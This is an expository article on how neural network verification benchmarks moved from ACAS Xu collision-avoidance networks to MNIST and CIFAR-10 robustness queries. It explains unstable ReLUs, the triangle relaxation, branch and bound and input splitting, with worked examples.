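# How early neural network verification moved to MNIST and CIFAR robustness benchmarks, and which verifiers that favored

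## Verification queries, bounds and unstable neurons

Neural network verification means proving mathematically how a trained network behaves on every input in a given set. Testing covers only finitely many inputs, and the sets of interest are usually infinite. Programs that search for such proofs are called verifiers. In an early project, *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, instead studied image classifiers and asked whether a slight change to the pixels of a small image could change its label. Over the next three years, image classifiers became the usual test material. Whether that change favored some verifiers over others depends on what a verifier computes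 and where it loses precision, and much of that depends on one kind of neuron, the unstable neuron.

### What a verifier has to prove

A verification query consists of a network $f$, a set $C$ of allowed inputs and a condition $P$ on the outputs. The question is whether the condition holds for every allowed input:

$$\text{for all } x \in C:\quad P(f(x)).$$

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) states the problem in this form, which covers both kinds of network. For ACAS Xu, $C$ can be all sensor readings in which the other aircraft is far enough away, and $P$ the requirement that the network advise "clear of conflict". A single input in $C$ that violates $P$ is a counterexample and disproves the property.

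For image classifiers the usual query concerns robustness. Take an image $x_0$ whose true class is $t$, and allow every pixel to move by at most $\varepsilon$. The allowed inputs then form an L-infinity ball of radius $\varepsilon$, which is geometrically a box:

$$C = \{x : |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i\}.$$

The network gives each class $j$ a score $f_j(x)$ and picks the class with the highest one. The image is robust if the true class stays ahead of each other class everywhere in the box:

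$$f_t(x) - f_j(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in C \text{ and every } j \ne t.$$

With ten classes, that makes nine inequalities. Tjeng and colleagues also require each pixel to stay between 0 and 1, so that the perturbed image is still valid. On that scale, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 steps between black and white.

The difference $f_t(x) - f_j(x)$ is the margin over class $j$, and the whole query comes down to the sign of one number, the smallest margin that any allowed input can produce:

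$$\min_{x \in C,\; j \ne t} \big( f_t(x) - f_j(x) \big) > 0.$$

Bunel and colleagues show that the same reduction works for any combination of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", because extra layers at the end of the network can express the combination. With this reduction, a verifier can prove robustness by finding any valid lower bound above zero, without computing the minimum itself. A crude bound can therefore be enough when the true margin is large, but it may fall below zero and prove nothing when the margin is small.

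### Phases, bounds and the number of cases

These networks alternate linear layers with ReLU activation functions, which compute $y = \max(x, 0)$ for each neuron. A ReLU has two phases. It is active when its input is positive and outputs the input unchanged; it is inactive when its input is negative and outputs 0. It is linear in each phase. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) points out that a query in which every ReLU's phase is fixed is a linear program, a problem with linear constraints that standard solvers handle well.

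The query often determines a neuron's phase. A verifier starts from the allowed range of each input and computes a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on the input of each neuron. The method that requires the least computation is interval arithmetic, which computes the upper bound from the upper end of every range with a positive weight and the lower end of every range with a negative weight, and the lower bound from the opposite ends. If $l \ge 0$, the neuron is active for all of $C$. If $u \le 0$, it is inactive for all of $C$. Tjeng and colleagues call these neurons stably active and stably inactive. A neuron with $l < 0 < u$ is unstable.

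Whether a neuron counts as unstable depends partly on how tight the bounds are. A neuron whose input never changes sign still counts as unstable if the computed range includes both signs. Interval arithmetic gives the tightest possible range in the first layer, where the pixels vary independently. In later layers it does not account for neurons sharing inputs, so the ranges grow wider than necessary, and each loose range widens the ranges in the layers that follow.

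An unstable neuron can be in either of two phases, so $k$ unstable neurons give up to $2^k$ combinations. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which would give about $10^{90}$ combinations if all of them were unstable. This is an upper limit because many combinations match no actual input. Still, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

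Bunel and colleagues use an example small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −2 and 2, two ReLUs and one output:

$$a = \max(x_1 + x_2, 0), \qquad b = \max(-x_1 - x_2, 0), \qquad y = -a - b.$$

The query is whether $y > -5$ for all allowed inputs. Both neurons receive inputs between −4 and 4, so both are unstable and there are four phase combinations. But the input of $b$ is always the negative of the input of $a$, so the two are never positive together. The smallest value of $y$ is therefore −4, and the property holds. Interval arithmetic cannot prove this because the intervals allow $a = 4$ and $b = 4$ at the same time, which gives only $y \ge -8$.

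### The triangle relaxation

Ehlers proposed a better way to treat an unstable neuron without deciding its phase. He replaced the bent line $y = \max(x, 0)$ by three linear inequalities:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(x - l)}{u - l}.$$

On a graph of $y$ against $x$, they enclose a triangle with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. Every true input-output pair of the neuron lies on the two lower edges. The triangle is a convex relaxation, meaning a convex set that contains all the neuron's real behavior plus some that cannot occur. Replacing each unstable ReLU with its triangle turns the whole query into one linear program, which *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, a 2020 paper on tighter relaxations, describes as relatively easy to solve in practice. If the linear program's minimum is positive, the true minimum is too, because the relaxed problem includes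 every real case.

A stable neuron introduces no slack. Over its input range, the graph of the ReLU is a straight segment, $y = x$ if the neuron is always active and $y = 0$ if it is always inactive. A straight segment is already convex, so the verifier can use it without relaxing it. A query without unstable neurons is therefore a linear program, and the relaxation gives the exact answer.

For an unstable neuron with bounds $l$ and $u$, the triangle has area $-ul/2$, and its greatest height above the true output is $-ul/(u - l)$, at $x = 0$. Halving both bounds cuts the area to a quarter. A relaxation is therefore looser when more neurons are unstable and when the range at each of them is wider.

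In the small example, the triangle relaxation proves the property without splitting into cases. With $l = -4$ and $u = 4$, the upper inequalities are $a \le (x_1 + x_2 + 4)/2$ and $b \le (-x_1 - x_2 + 4)/2$. Adding them gives $a + b \le 4$, hence $y \ge -4$. Flipping one sign, so that $b = \max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$, leaves the smallest true value of $y$ at −4, but the two inequalities now add up to $a + b \le x_1 + 4$, which can reach 6. The relaxation then gives only $y \ge -6$, so it cannot prove the property $y > -5$, even though the property is still true.

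A different convex relaxation of each neuron would not help here. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the triangle is already the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU with given bounds. Relaxing each neuron separately still does not give the tightest relaxation of the whole network, because it lets $a$ and $b$ both sit at the top of their triangles even though no real input puts them both there.

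### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier that relies on the triangles alone has to return "unknown" for the altered example. Such a verifier is incomplete, meaning that its proofs are valid but it may fail to prove a property that holds. A complete verifier, given enough time, ends every query with a proof or a counterexample. As Tjeng and colleagues observe, a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, because it too leaves some queries open. A benchmark with a time limit therefore compares both kinds by the number of queries they settle.

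Verifiers fall into a few families. Satisfiability-based search assigns phases to neurons as a logic solver assigns truth values, and backtracks when the choices contradict each other. Reluplex combines this search with the simplex algorithm for linear programs, and Ehlers's Planet combines a satisfiability solver with the triangle relaxation. Mixed-integer programming represents the phase of each unstable neuron by a variable that must be 0 or 1 and uses a general-purpose solver for the search, as in Tjeng and colleagues' MIPVerify. Bound propagation passes intervals or linear inequalities through the layers and checks whether the output bounds are tight enough to prove the property. DeepPoly, a well-known example, uses a simplified triangle relaxation. Branch and bound computes a bound with a relaxation. If the bound is too loose, it splits the query into cases and repeats the process on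 each.

The altered example shows how branch and bound closes the gap that a relaxation leaves. The verifier first splits on the phase of $a$. In the inactive case, $a = 0$ and the triangle for $b$ gives $y \ge -4$, which is enough to complete the proof for that case. In the active case the bound is still −6, so the verifier also splits on $b$. Both halves give −4, which completes the proof after three cases instead of four. The saving is trivial here, but in a large network a good bound near the top of the search removes all the combinations below it.

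These families overlap. Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex and Planet are special cases of branch and bound, and Salman and colleagues note that many exact verifiers use relaxations internally to save time. A 2026 paper on certified training, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes branch and bound as the typical approach to complete verification and interval bound propagation as the incomplete method that needs the least compute. Networks on which relaxations are tight should therefore help almost every modern verifier, especially those that rely only on a relaxation.

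*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) states that branch and bound works well on smaller networks with relatively few unstable neurons. When there are many, fixing the phase of one neuron changes the bound very little, so the search has to go deeper.

### Scores, training methods and datasets

A robustness query concerns one image, so researchers run it on many test images and report a percentage. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. It depends on the network, the test set and $\varepsilon$, but not on the verifier. Certified accuracy is the share for which a particular verifier proves this robustness, so it can never exceed adversarial accuracy. Attacks give an upper bound on adversarial accuracy. The most common attack is projected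 gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that increases the network's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball. Suppose the network misclassifies 12 of 100 images, either unperturbed or after PGD, and a verifier proves 70 others robust. The adversarial accuracy then lies between 70% and 88%, and the remaining 18 images are undecided. A low certified accuracy can result from a fragile network or a weak verifier.

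Such percentages depend on which label the definition of robustness uses. Tjeng and colleagues require the network to predict the true label throughout the ball, so an image that it already misclassifies counts as a failure. Salman and colleagues define robustness relative to the label the network predicts for the original image, whether or not that label is correct.

How the network was trained also matters. An undefended network is trained only for ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training uses perturbed inputs found by an attack such as PGD, so it minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, the largest error that any allowed perturbation can cause. Certified training minimizes an upper bound on that loss, computed with a relaxation. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, note that certified training tends to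 make proofs easier to find.

Most of the images come from two public datasets. MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges distribute, contains 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is grayscale and measures 28 by 28 pixels, so an MNIST network has 784 inputs. Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton created CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 color photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 of them reserved for testing. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so a CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs, compared with five for an ACAS Xu network.

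## Which networks verifiers were tested on, 2017 to 2020

ACAS Xu gave many groups their first shared test material, which came from a real engineering problem. The system gives turning advice when another aircraft comes near. Its developers had stored this advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, and Katz and colleagues report concern that such a table might not fit in certified avionics hardware. Neural networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 MB. Earlier certification work had relied partly on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out wrong advice in encounters that weren't simulated.

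### ACAS Xu and the other early test sets

Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, two angles, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers discretized the last two and produced a separate network for each combination of values, 45 in total. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, and outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

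Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, based on what the advisories mean. If the intruder is directly ahead, for example, the network must never advise "clear of conflict". If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network must advise a strong right turn. Some properties apply to one network and others to nearly all 45. Reluplex timed out on one property, and on four of the 45 networks for another. It also found a fault in one network, which should have kept advising "weak left" or switched to "clear of conflict" but did neither at one input. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

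In the same paper, Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, the query that later dominated the image benchmarks. They took one ACAS Xu network and five arbitrary input points, and checked whether the advisory stays the same in an L-infinity ball around each point, using five radii from 0.01 to 0.1. At one of the points, the proof took 6 seconds for the smallest radius and 14,560 seconds for the largest.

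Ehlers also tested the robustness of a small network with physical inputs. His CollisionDetection network takes six numbers describing two vehicles on curved paths and predicts whether they will collide. It has 21 ReLUs and a layer of max-pooling nodes, each outputting the largest of its four inputs. For 100 simulated encounters, he used binary search between 0 and 0.05 to find the largest $\varepsilon$ at which the prediction could not change. These searches produced 500 queries.

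Ehlers's second test case was an MNIST classifier. He had to simplify a standard architecture because computing one bound on one neuron of the original network took more than 30 minutes. The smaller network classified 95.05% of test digits correctly. He ran seven queries on it, only three of which concerned noise on an actual image, a handwritten 3. His verifier, Planet, took just under two minutes to prove that the network would not classify the digit as a 4 if each pixel away from the border changed by at most 8% of the intensity range. With a limit of 12%, it timed out after four hours. The last query allowed larger changes but limited how much the noise could differ between neighboring pixels, which Ehlers considered closer to stains on scanned paper. Planet completed that proof in about nine minutes.

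In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) reused 188 ACAS Xu queries and the 500 CollisionDetection queries. They added a new set, PCAMNIST, to find out what makes a query hard. Its networks receive a digit's first $k$ principal components, the directions in which the MNIST images vary most, and predict whether the digit is odd or even. The group trained networks with 5 to 784 inputs, two to seven layers and 10 to 100 neurons per layer. The property bounds how far the score for "odd" can exceed the score for "even", and the group could adjust that bound to make the property true or false by any chosen margin.

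No method solved more than half of the PCAMNIST queries. Queries with small margins were much harder than those with large margins, and the solvers' running times followed similar trends. Bunel and colleagues inferred that hard properties seem to be hard in themselves, not just for a particular solver. That would be evidence against the idea that a test set can favor one kind of verifier, but they compared only search methods and general-purpose optimizers. They did not test pure bound propagation methods, so it is unclear whether the same queries are hard for those.

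Another early test set, TwinStream, consists of 81 networks whose output is constant, and the only property to verify is that the output is positive. Bunel and colleagues designed the networks so that neurons in the same layer are highly correlated. This should make them difficult for the simplest relaxations, because those relax each neuron separately.

None of the networks used to test Reluplex, Planet or Bunel's branch and bound was trained for robustness, as far as the papers describe the training.

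### The move to image classifiers

Testing began to shift toward MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2018, when Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, in *AI2*, evaluated their verifier only on those datasets. The verifier encloses all allowed inputs in a geometric shape, then computes shapes that contain every possible output of each layer in turn. The group trained fully connected networks with 60 to 1,800 neurons and convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The largest convolutional network had about 53,000 neurons.

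In their queries, only pixels already close to full brightness could become brighter, each independently of the others, so the queries did not yet cover full L-infinity balls. In the paper's example, 84 of the 784 pixels in an image of an 8 could change. Ten images and six brightness thresholds gave 60 queries per dataset.

Gehr and colleagues also ran Reluplex on the fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of one hour per query. AI2 and Reluplex verified roughly the same properties on networks of up to about 600 neurons. On a network with 1,200 neurons, the more precise of the two AI2 settings proved 57 of the 60 properties and Reluplex proved 3. On one with 1,800 neurons, that AI2 setting proved 45 and Reluplex proved none, although Reluplex found some counterexamples. Reluplex could not be run on the convolutional networks because it did not support convolutional layers. Both the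 size and the layer types of the new test networks therefore put the older verifier at a disadvantage.

In the same year, researchers began promoting verifiers for their speed. Weng, Zhang and colleagues presented Fast-Lin, a bound propagation method, in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018). Fast-Lin takes about as much computation per layer as the matrix products in an ordinary forward pass. They report that it was at least 100 times faster than methods based on linear programming, with bounds of similar quality. They left convolutional layers and large classifiers for ImageNet, a dataset of much larger photographs, to future work.

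Neurify, the verifier introduced in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), had the most varied test set of the period. It included ACAS Xu, four MNIST networks, malware detectors and a network that steers a car. Three of the MNIST networks are fully connected, with standard accuracies between 96.59% and 98.27%. The fourth is convolutional and comes from a paper by Wong and Kolter on provable defenses, so by 2018 a verifier had already been tested on a network from research on robust training.

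From then on, most new test sets contained only images. Tjeng and colleagues evaluated MIPVerify on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a group at ETH Zurich did the same with four successive tools, DeepZ, DeepPoly, RefineZono and RefinePoly. Many of these networks were trained with adversarial or certified training. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer catalogued the test sets in *DNNV* (2021) while building a program that translates queries between verifiers. For most of the later networks, they list the architecture but not the number of ReLUs.

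| Verifier | Networks | Inputs | ReLUs or architecture | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex (2017) | ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 each | Ten advisory properties; robustness at five points |
| Planet (2017) | CollisionDetection; one MNIST network | 6; 784 | 21; 18, both with max-pooling | Robustness; seven queries about digits |
| BaB and BaBSB (2017) | ACAS Xu; CollisionDetection; PCAMNIST | 5; 6; 5 to 784 | 300; 21; 40 to 400 | As above; limit on the score for "odd" |
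| MIPVerify (2017) | Five MNIST and two CIFAR-10 networks | 784; 3,072 | Fully connected, convolutional, residual | Robustness |
| AI2 (2018) | MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks | 784; 3,072 | 60 to about 53,000 neurons | Same label after brightening |
| Neurify (2018) | ACAS Xu; MNIST; Drebin; DAVE | 5; 784; 545,334; 30,000 | 300; 48 to 4,804; 100 to 400; 10,276 | Advisories; robustness; malware labels; steering angle |
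| DeepZ (2018) | Ten MNIST and five CIFAR-10 networks | 784; 3,072 | Fully connected, convolutional, residual | Robustness |
| DeepPoly (2019) | Eight MNIST and five CIFAR-10 networks | 784; 3,072 | Fully connected, convolutional | Robustness |
| RefineZono (2019) | Eight MNIST and two CIFAR-10 networks | 784; 3,072 | Fully connected, convolutional | Robustness |
| RefinePoly (2019) | Six MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks | 784; 3,072 | Fully connected, convolutional, residual | Robustness |
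| Marabou (2019) | ACAS Xu; CollisionDetection | 5; 6 | 300; 21 before conversion of the max-pooling nodes | Advisories; robustness |

Three rows include residual networks, which have connections that skip layers. DeepZ and DeepPoly also ran on a few networks with smooth activation functions (sigmoid and tanh), which most other tools could not handle.

### Counting the benchmarks

Shriver and colleagues list 19 benchmarks, 14 of which use MNIST or CIFAR-10 data. The 14 include PCAMNIST, where most of the networks take only a reduced version of each digit as input. The other five benchmarks are ACAS Xu, CollisionDetection, TwinStream, and Neurify's malware and driving sets. Eight of the 19 come from the four ETH Zurich tools.

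The catalogue covers only the 13 verifiers that DNNV supports, at a time when Shriver and colleagues counted more than 20 verification algorithms. It omits AI2 and Fast-Lin. In five cases, it also lists the MNIST and CIFAR-10 parts of one paper as two benchmarks. If each pair counts once, the share of benchmarks that use MNIST or CIFAR-10 images falls from 74% to 64% (nine of 14), and the ETH Zurich tools account for four benchmarks.

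The catalogue names five papers that used ACAS Xu and three that used CollisionDetection, but no more than two that used any one image benchmark. New image test sets appeared often, and other groups seldom ran their tools on exactly the same networks and queries. Two papers from this period that report results on "MNIST" can therefore have tested networks of very different size and training. ACAS Xu remained the better common reference for comparing verifiers across papers.

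### Why image queries spread

The best documented reason for the move to MNIST and CIFAR robustness benchmarks is the discovery of adversarial examples. Researchers had found that a tiny change to the input can change the class an accurate image classifier predicts, and many groups proposed training methods as defenses. Gehr and colleagues open their paper with this problem and present AI2 partly as a way to certify the defenses, which attacks cannot do.

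The AI2 paper tested one MNIST architecture with ordinary training and with three defenses. For each of 20 images, it computed the direction in which a common attack would push the image, then searched for the longest step in that direction for which AI2 could still prove that the label would not change. The average was 0.026 for the undefended network and 0.209 for the one trained against PGD. The allowed inputs form a line rather than a box, so these averages are a poor measure of robustness in a full L-infinity ball. But the experiment gave verification a new use, comparing defenses, which required image classifiers because the defenses had been developed for them.

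A simpler explanation for the choice of MNIST in particular is its popularity. Ehlers calls it the most commonly used benchmark for comparing machine learning approaches. Verification researchers who used it could rely on readers knowing the task and on training software that already supported it.

Another likely reason is that robustness queries need no expert in the application. This is an inference, but the ACAS Xu results make it plausible. The second of the ten ACAS Xu properties requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The failure later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, which may have been a turn. Even a property that sounded obviously right therefore needed someone who knew the system to assess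 it. For an image classifier, a program can write the query from the test label and a radius. The catalogue lists ten properties for ACAS Xu and 10,000 for MIPVerify's MNIST benchmark, as many as MNIST has test images.

Researchers can also adjust how hard the queries are by changing the radius. On Neurify's convolutional MNIST network, Wang and colleagues proved 86% of images robust at a radius of 5 (apparently on the scale from 0 to 255) but only 1% at a radius of 10. They found counterexamples for 2% and 9%, respectively, so the share of undecided images rose from 12% to 90%. In *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020) say they chose the radii for one test set so that it would contain both true and false properties, with more true ones. This is a reasonable way to build a benchmark, but it makes the share of queries a verifier solves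 depend heavily on the chosen radii.

Research groups also shared defended networks. The acknowledgments in the MIPVerify paper name the researchers who supplied networks, and Neurify's convolutional network also came from other researchers. Reusing a network saves the work of training it and allows direct comparison with the bound its creators published. It is unclear how much this sharing contributed to the spread of MNIST and CIFAR benchmarks, since no paper gives it as the main reason for its choice of test set.

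File formats also mattered, though their effect is less clear. Shriver and colleagues found that most benchmarks existed only in the format of the verifier they were created for. Reluplex and Neurify had properties written into their source code. MIPVerify accepted only robustness properties, so it could not run most ACAS Xu queries without translation. Of the 223 pairs of verifier and benchmark that Shriver and colleagues considered possible, 68 worked without extra tools and 166 worked with DNNV.

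Under these conditions, it was probably easier to train a few new networks on public images than to convert another group's files. The four ETH Zurich tools shared their input formats, so that group could easily keep using similar test sets. But formats cannot be the whole explanation, because other researchers thought ACAS Xu was worth converting at least twice, once for the branch-and-bound tools and once for RefineZono.

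### Control networks and other tasks after 2018

Some test sets outside MNIST and CIFAR-10 were large. The Drebin networks that Neurify was tested on classify Android apps as harmless or malicious from 545,334 input features, although they have at most 400 ReLUs. The property to verify is that adding permissions to a malicious app, without changing what the app does, cannot make it look harmless. DAVE is a convolutional network that turns a camera image into a steering direction. Wang and colleagues tested whether the direction stays within 30 degrees of the original under four kinds of change: L-infinity perturbations, perturbations with a limited sum over all pixels, brightness changes and contrast changes.

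Neurify settled 162 of 220 queries on the DAVE steering task within an hour each, 80 as true and 82 as false. This showed that a verifier could handle camera images without reducing the question to a class label. Shriver and colleagues call DAVE a "potentially great benchmark" but report that no other verifier had used it, which they blame on its format.

ACAS Xu remained in use mainly in work on complete verifiers. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, was tested on it in 2019, and the verifier nnenum in 2020. Wang and colleagues had used it to compare Neurify with their earlier tool, ReluVal, and found Neurify 20 times faster on average, which they attribute to a tighter linear relaxation. Tighter relaxations therefore helped on control networks too, at least in a verifier that could then split the query.

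Wu and colleagues evaluated Marabou on both old and new benchmarks. They ran four of the ACAS Xu properties on all 45 networks, for a total of 180 queries. Another 200 queries used TinyTaxiNet, a pair of networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a small camera image. One has 2,048 inputs and 128 ReLUs, and the other has 128 inputs and 176 ReLUs. These queries test whether slight noise in the image can shift the estimated distance to the centerline by more than 3 or 9 meters. The last 300 queries used three MNIST networks with 100 to 400 ReLUs in 10 or 20 narrow layers. The group chose these unusually deep networks to stress-test its methods, and acknowledged that shallower ones may be enough to recognize digits and are easier to verify.

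Because Wu and colleagues ran one program on all three sets, their evaluation shows how the choice of networks can change a ranking. They compared two ways to divide a query among eight processor cores, splitting the range of an input and splitting on the phase of a ReLU. The table also includes Marabou on a single core with no division.

| Test set | Queries | Solved by splitting inputs | Solved by splitting ReLUs | Solved on a single core |
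|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 175 | 170 | 141 |
| TinyTaxiNet | 200 | 144 | 181 | 175 |
| MNIST | 300 | 97 | 203 | 151 |

Splitting inputs was slightly better than splitting ReLUs on ACAS Xu, but on MNIST it solved fewer than half as many queries, and fewer than the single core did. Testing only on ACAS Xu would therefore have favored the method that did worst on MNIST. Wu and colleagues attribute the MNIST result to the number of inputs, because narrowing the range of one input among hundreds rarely fixes the phase of any neuron.

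## How a small box around an image changes the verification problem

Splitting the inputs worked for Marabou on ACAS Xu and failed on MNIST because the two kinds of query allow very different sets of inputs. Both sets are boxes, in which each input varies independently between its own lower and upper limits. An ACAS Xu box has five dimensions, some of them very wide, while the L-infinity ball around an MNIST digit has 784 narrow ones. The number and width of the dimensions affect how many neurons are unstable at the start and which ways of splitting the query are practical.

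### Wide ranges and narrow ranges

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) lists the exact limits for the ACAS Xu properties. The table compares three of these properties with two image queries.

| Query | Inputs that vary | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu property 7 | 5 | Distance 0 to 60,760; both angles −3.14 to 3.14; own speed 100 to 1,200; intruder's speed 0 to 1,200 |
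| ACAS Xu property 3 | 5 | Distance 1,500 to 1,800; direction to intruder −0.06 to 0.06; intruder's heading at least 3.10; own speed at least 980; intruder's speed at least 960 |
| ACAS Xu property 4 | 4 | As property 3, but heading fixed at 0; own speed at least 1,000; intruder's speed 700 to 800 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 784 | Each pixel within 0.1 of its original value |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 3,072 | Each color value within 2/255 of its original value |

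Property 7 forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large, and it covers nearly the whole input space of its network. Other properties let some inputs vary widely and restrict others to a narrow range. An image query allows every pixel the same maximum change, ε. With ε = 0.1, each pixel can take at most a fifth of the values between black and white, so the box around a 784-pixel image fills at most $0.2^{784}$, or about $10^{-548}$, of the space of possible images.

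An image query therefore covers a far smaller input volume than property 7. It can still be hard to verify because each neuron adds up the changes in all the pixels it receives.

### How far the box can move a neuron

A neuron in the first layer computes $z = w \cdot x + b$ before its ReLU, where $w$ holds its weights. Call its value at the original image $z_0 = w \cdot x_0 + b$. If pixel $i$ changes by $\delta_i$, the neuron's input changes by $w_i \delta_i$. No $\delta_i$ can exceed ε in size, so

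$$|z - z_0| = \Big|\sum_i w_i \delta_i\Big| \le \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1.$$

The sum of the absolute weights, $\|w\|_1$, is called the L1 norm of $w$. The neuron reaches the upper limit when every pixel with a positive weight rises by ε and every pixel with a negative weight falls by ε. The opposite changes produce the lower limit. The range of the neuron's input is therefore exactly

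$$[\,z_0 - \varepsilon\|w\|_1,\; z_0 + \varepsilon\|w\|_1\,],$$

and the neuron is stable if $|z_0| \ge \varepsilon\|w\|_1$.

With ε = 0.1, a neuron with a central value of 1.5 and an L1 norm of 20 has an input range of −0.5 to 3.5, so it is unstable. When the input is 0, the triangle relaxation allows an output of up to $3.5 \times 0.5 / 4 = 0.4375$, although the true output is 0. If the L1 norm is 10 instead, the range is 0.5 to 2.5, so the neuron is stable and needs no relaxation. The neuron becomes unstable once ε exceeds 0.075 with the larger norm, or 0.15 with the smaller one. Training can change both the norm and the central value, and therefore the number of unstable neurons.

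Limiting pixels to values between 0 and 1 narrows the true range somewhat. A black background pixel can only become brighter, so it contributes half as much variation as the formula assumes. The formula still gives valid bounds, but a verifier that uses each pixel's actual limits will find more stable neurons.

An L1 norm of 20 over 784 pixels means the weights average about 0.026 in absolute value. If all the weights were that size and each pixel changed at random by up to 0.1, the neuron's input would typically move by about 0.04, because most of the changes cancel, but in the worst case it would move by 2. Random testing would almost never make this neuron switch phase, but a verifier has to allow for it.

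For an ACAS Xu box, the same calculation uses a separate half-width $r_i$ for each input, and the neuron's input can move by $\sum_i |w_i| r_i$ from its value at the center. When the box covers nearly the whole input space, as in property 7, a first-layer neuron can be stable only if it has the same phase for nearly every encounter. Such a neuron adds almost no nonlinearity to the network, so most useful first-layer neurons are probably unstable from the start. In a small ball around an image, a neuron is stable if it keeps the same phase for slight variations of that image. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* reports that only a small proportion of the ReLUs in most networks need relaxing for a given input range. A verifier can prove more with a relaxation alone when the ball is smaller.

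### Halving the input ranges

Wang and colleagues' ReluVal is a branch-and-bound verifier that splits only the inputs. Whenever the output range it computes for a box is too wide to prove the property, it tries the box's midpoint as a counterexample and then halves one of the input ranges.

Their paper illustrates this with a small network that receives a distance $x$ between 4 and 6 and an angle $y$ between 1 and 5. Its two hidden neurons compute $2x + 3y$ and $x + y$, and the output is the first minus the second. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 20. Interval arithmetic gives the neurons ranges of 11 to 27 and 5 to 11, so the output seems to range from 0 to 22. Splitting the range of $y$ at 3 gives output ranges of 2 to 16 for the lower half and 6 to 20 for the upper half, which proves the property.

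ReluVal also reduces the need for such cuts by keeping a linear formula for each neuron. In the example, the formulas combine to $x + 2y$, which ranges from 6 to 16, so no cut is needed. At an unstable neuron, however, ReluVal may have to replace the formula with fixed numbers, which loses the connection to the inputs, so it still needs cuts on real networks.

Wang and colleagues prove that the error in the output range shrinks at least in proportion to $1/N$ when each input range is cut into $N$ equal parts. With $d$ inputs, this produces $N^d$ boxes. Halving each input range gives $2^5 = 32$ boxes for ACAS Xu and $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, for MNIST. Cutting each range into four parts gives 1,024 boxes for ACAS Xu, which is still easy to check.

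ReluVal did well on ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs. It completed all fifteen properties in its test set, ten from Katz and colleagues and five new ones, and was about 200 times faster than Reluplex on average. Property 6 took 47 seconds instead of 61 hours, and property 7 took about 2.6 hours, while Reluplex had timed out after a day. Both tools still took more than 30 hours on property 2. Some of the speedup probably came from parallelism, because ReluVal can check separate boxes on separate processor cores and Reluplex is hard to parallelize. But the machine had at most 16 cores, too few to explain a speedup of several thousand times on property 6.

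ReluVal uses the gradient and the width of each input's range to estimate how strongly that input can influence the output, then halves the range of the most influential one. Choosing the input this way reduced the average depth of the search by only 10.85% but the running time by up to 96%. Each level can double the number of boxes, so removing a few levels saves a lot of work.

In another test, ReluVal needed many boxes even though only one input varied. Wang and colleagues fixed four of the ACAS Xu inputs and let the distance range from 400 to 10,000. ReluVal cut this range into 262,144 pieces, proved that the network advised a strong right turn at distances up to 6,402.36, and found counterexamples beyond that. Producing that many pieces, $2^{18}$, takes eighteen successive halvings of the range. If those halvings were spread evenly over all five inputs, each input would get fewer than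 four. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so eighteen halvings would leave at least 766 of them with their full range.

The same paper includes a preliminary test on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. Out of 1,000 images, ReluVal proved 956 robust at a radius of 1 (apparently on the 0 to 255 scale) and 721 at a radius of 2. At larger radii the share fell quickly and timeouts became more common. Published results conflict at a radius of 5. Wang and colleagues report proofs for 39.4% of 5,000 images, but the later Neurify paper, largely by the same researchers, reports that ReluVal always timed out from that radius on for the MNIST networks tested there. The time limits may have differed, but either way ReluVal was reliable only at very small radii.

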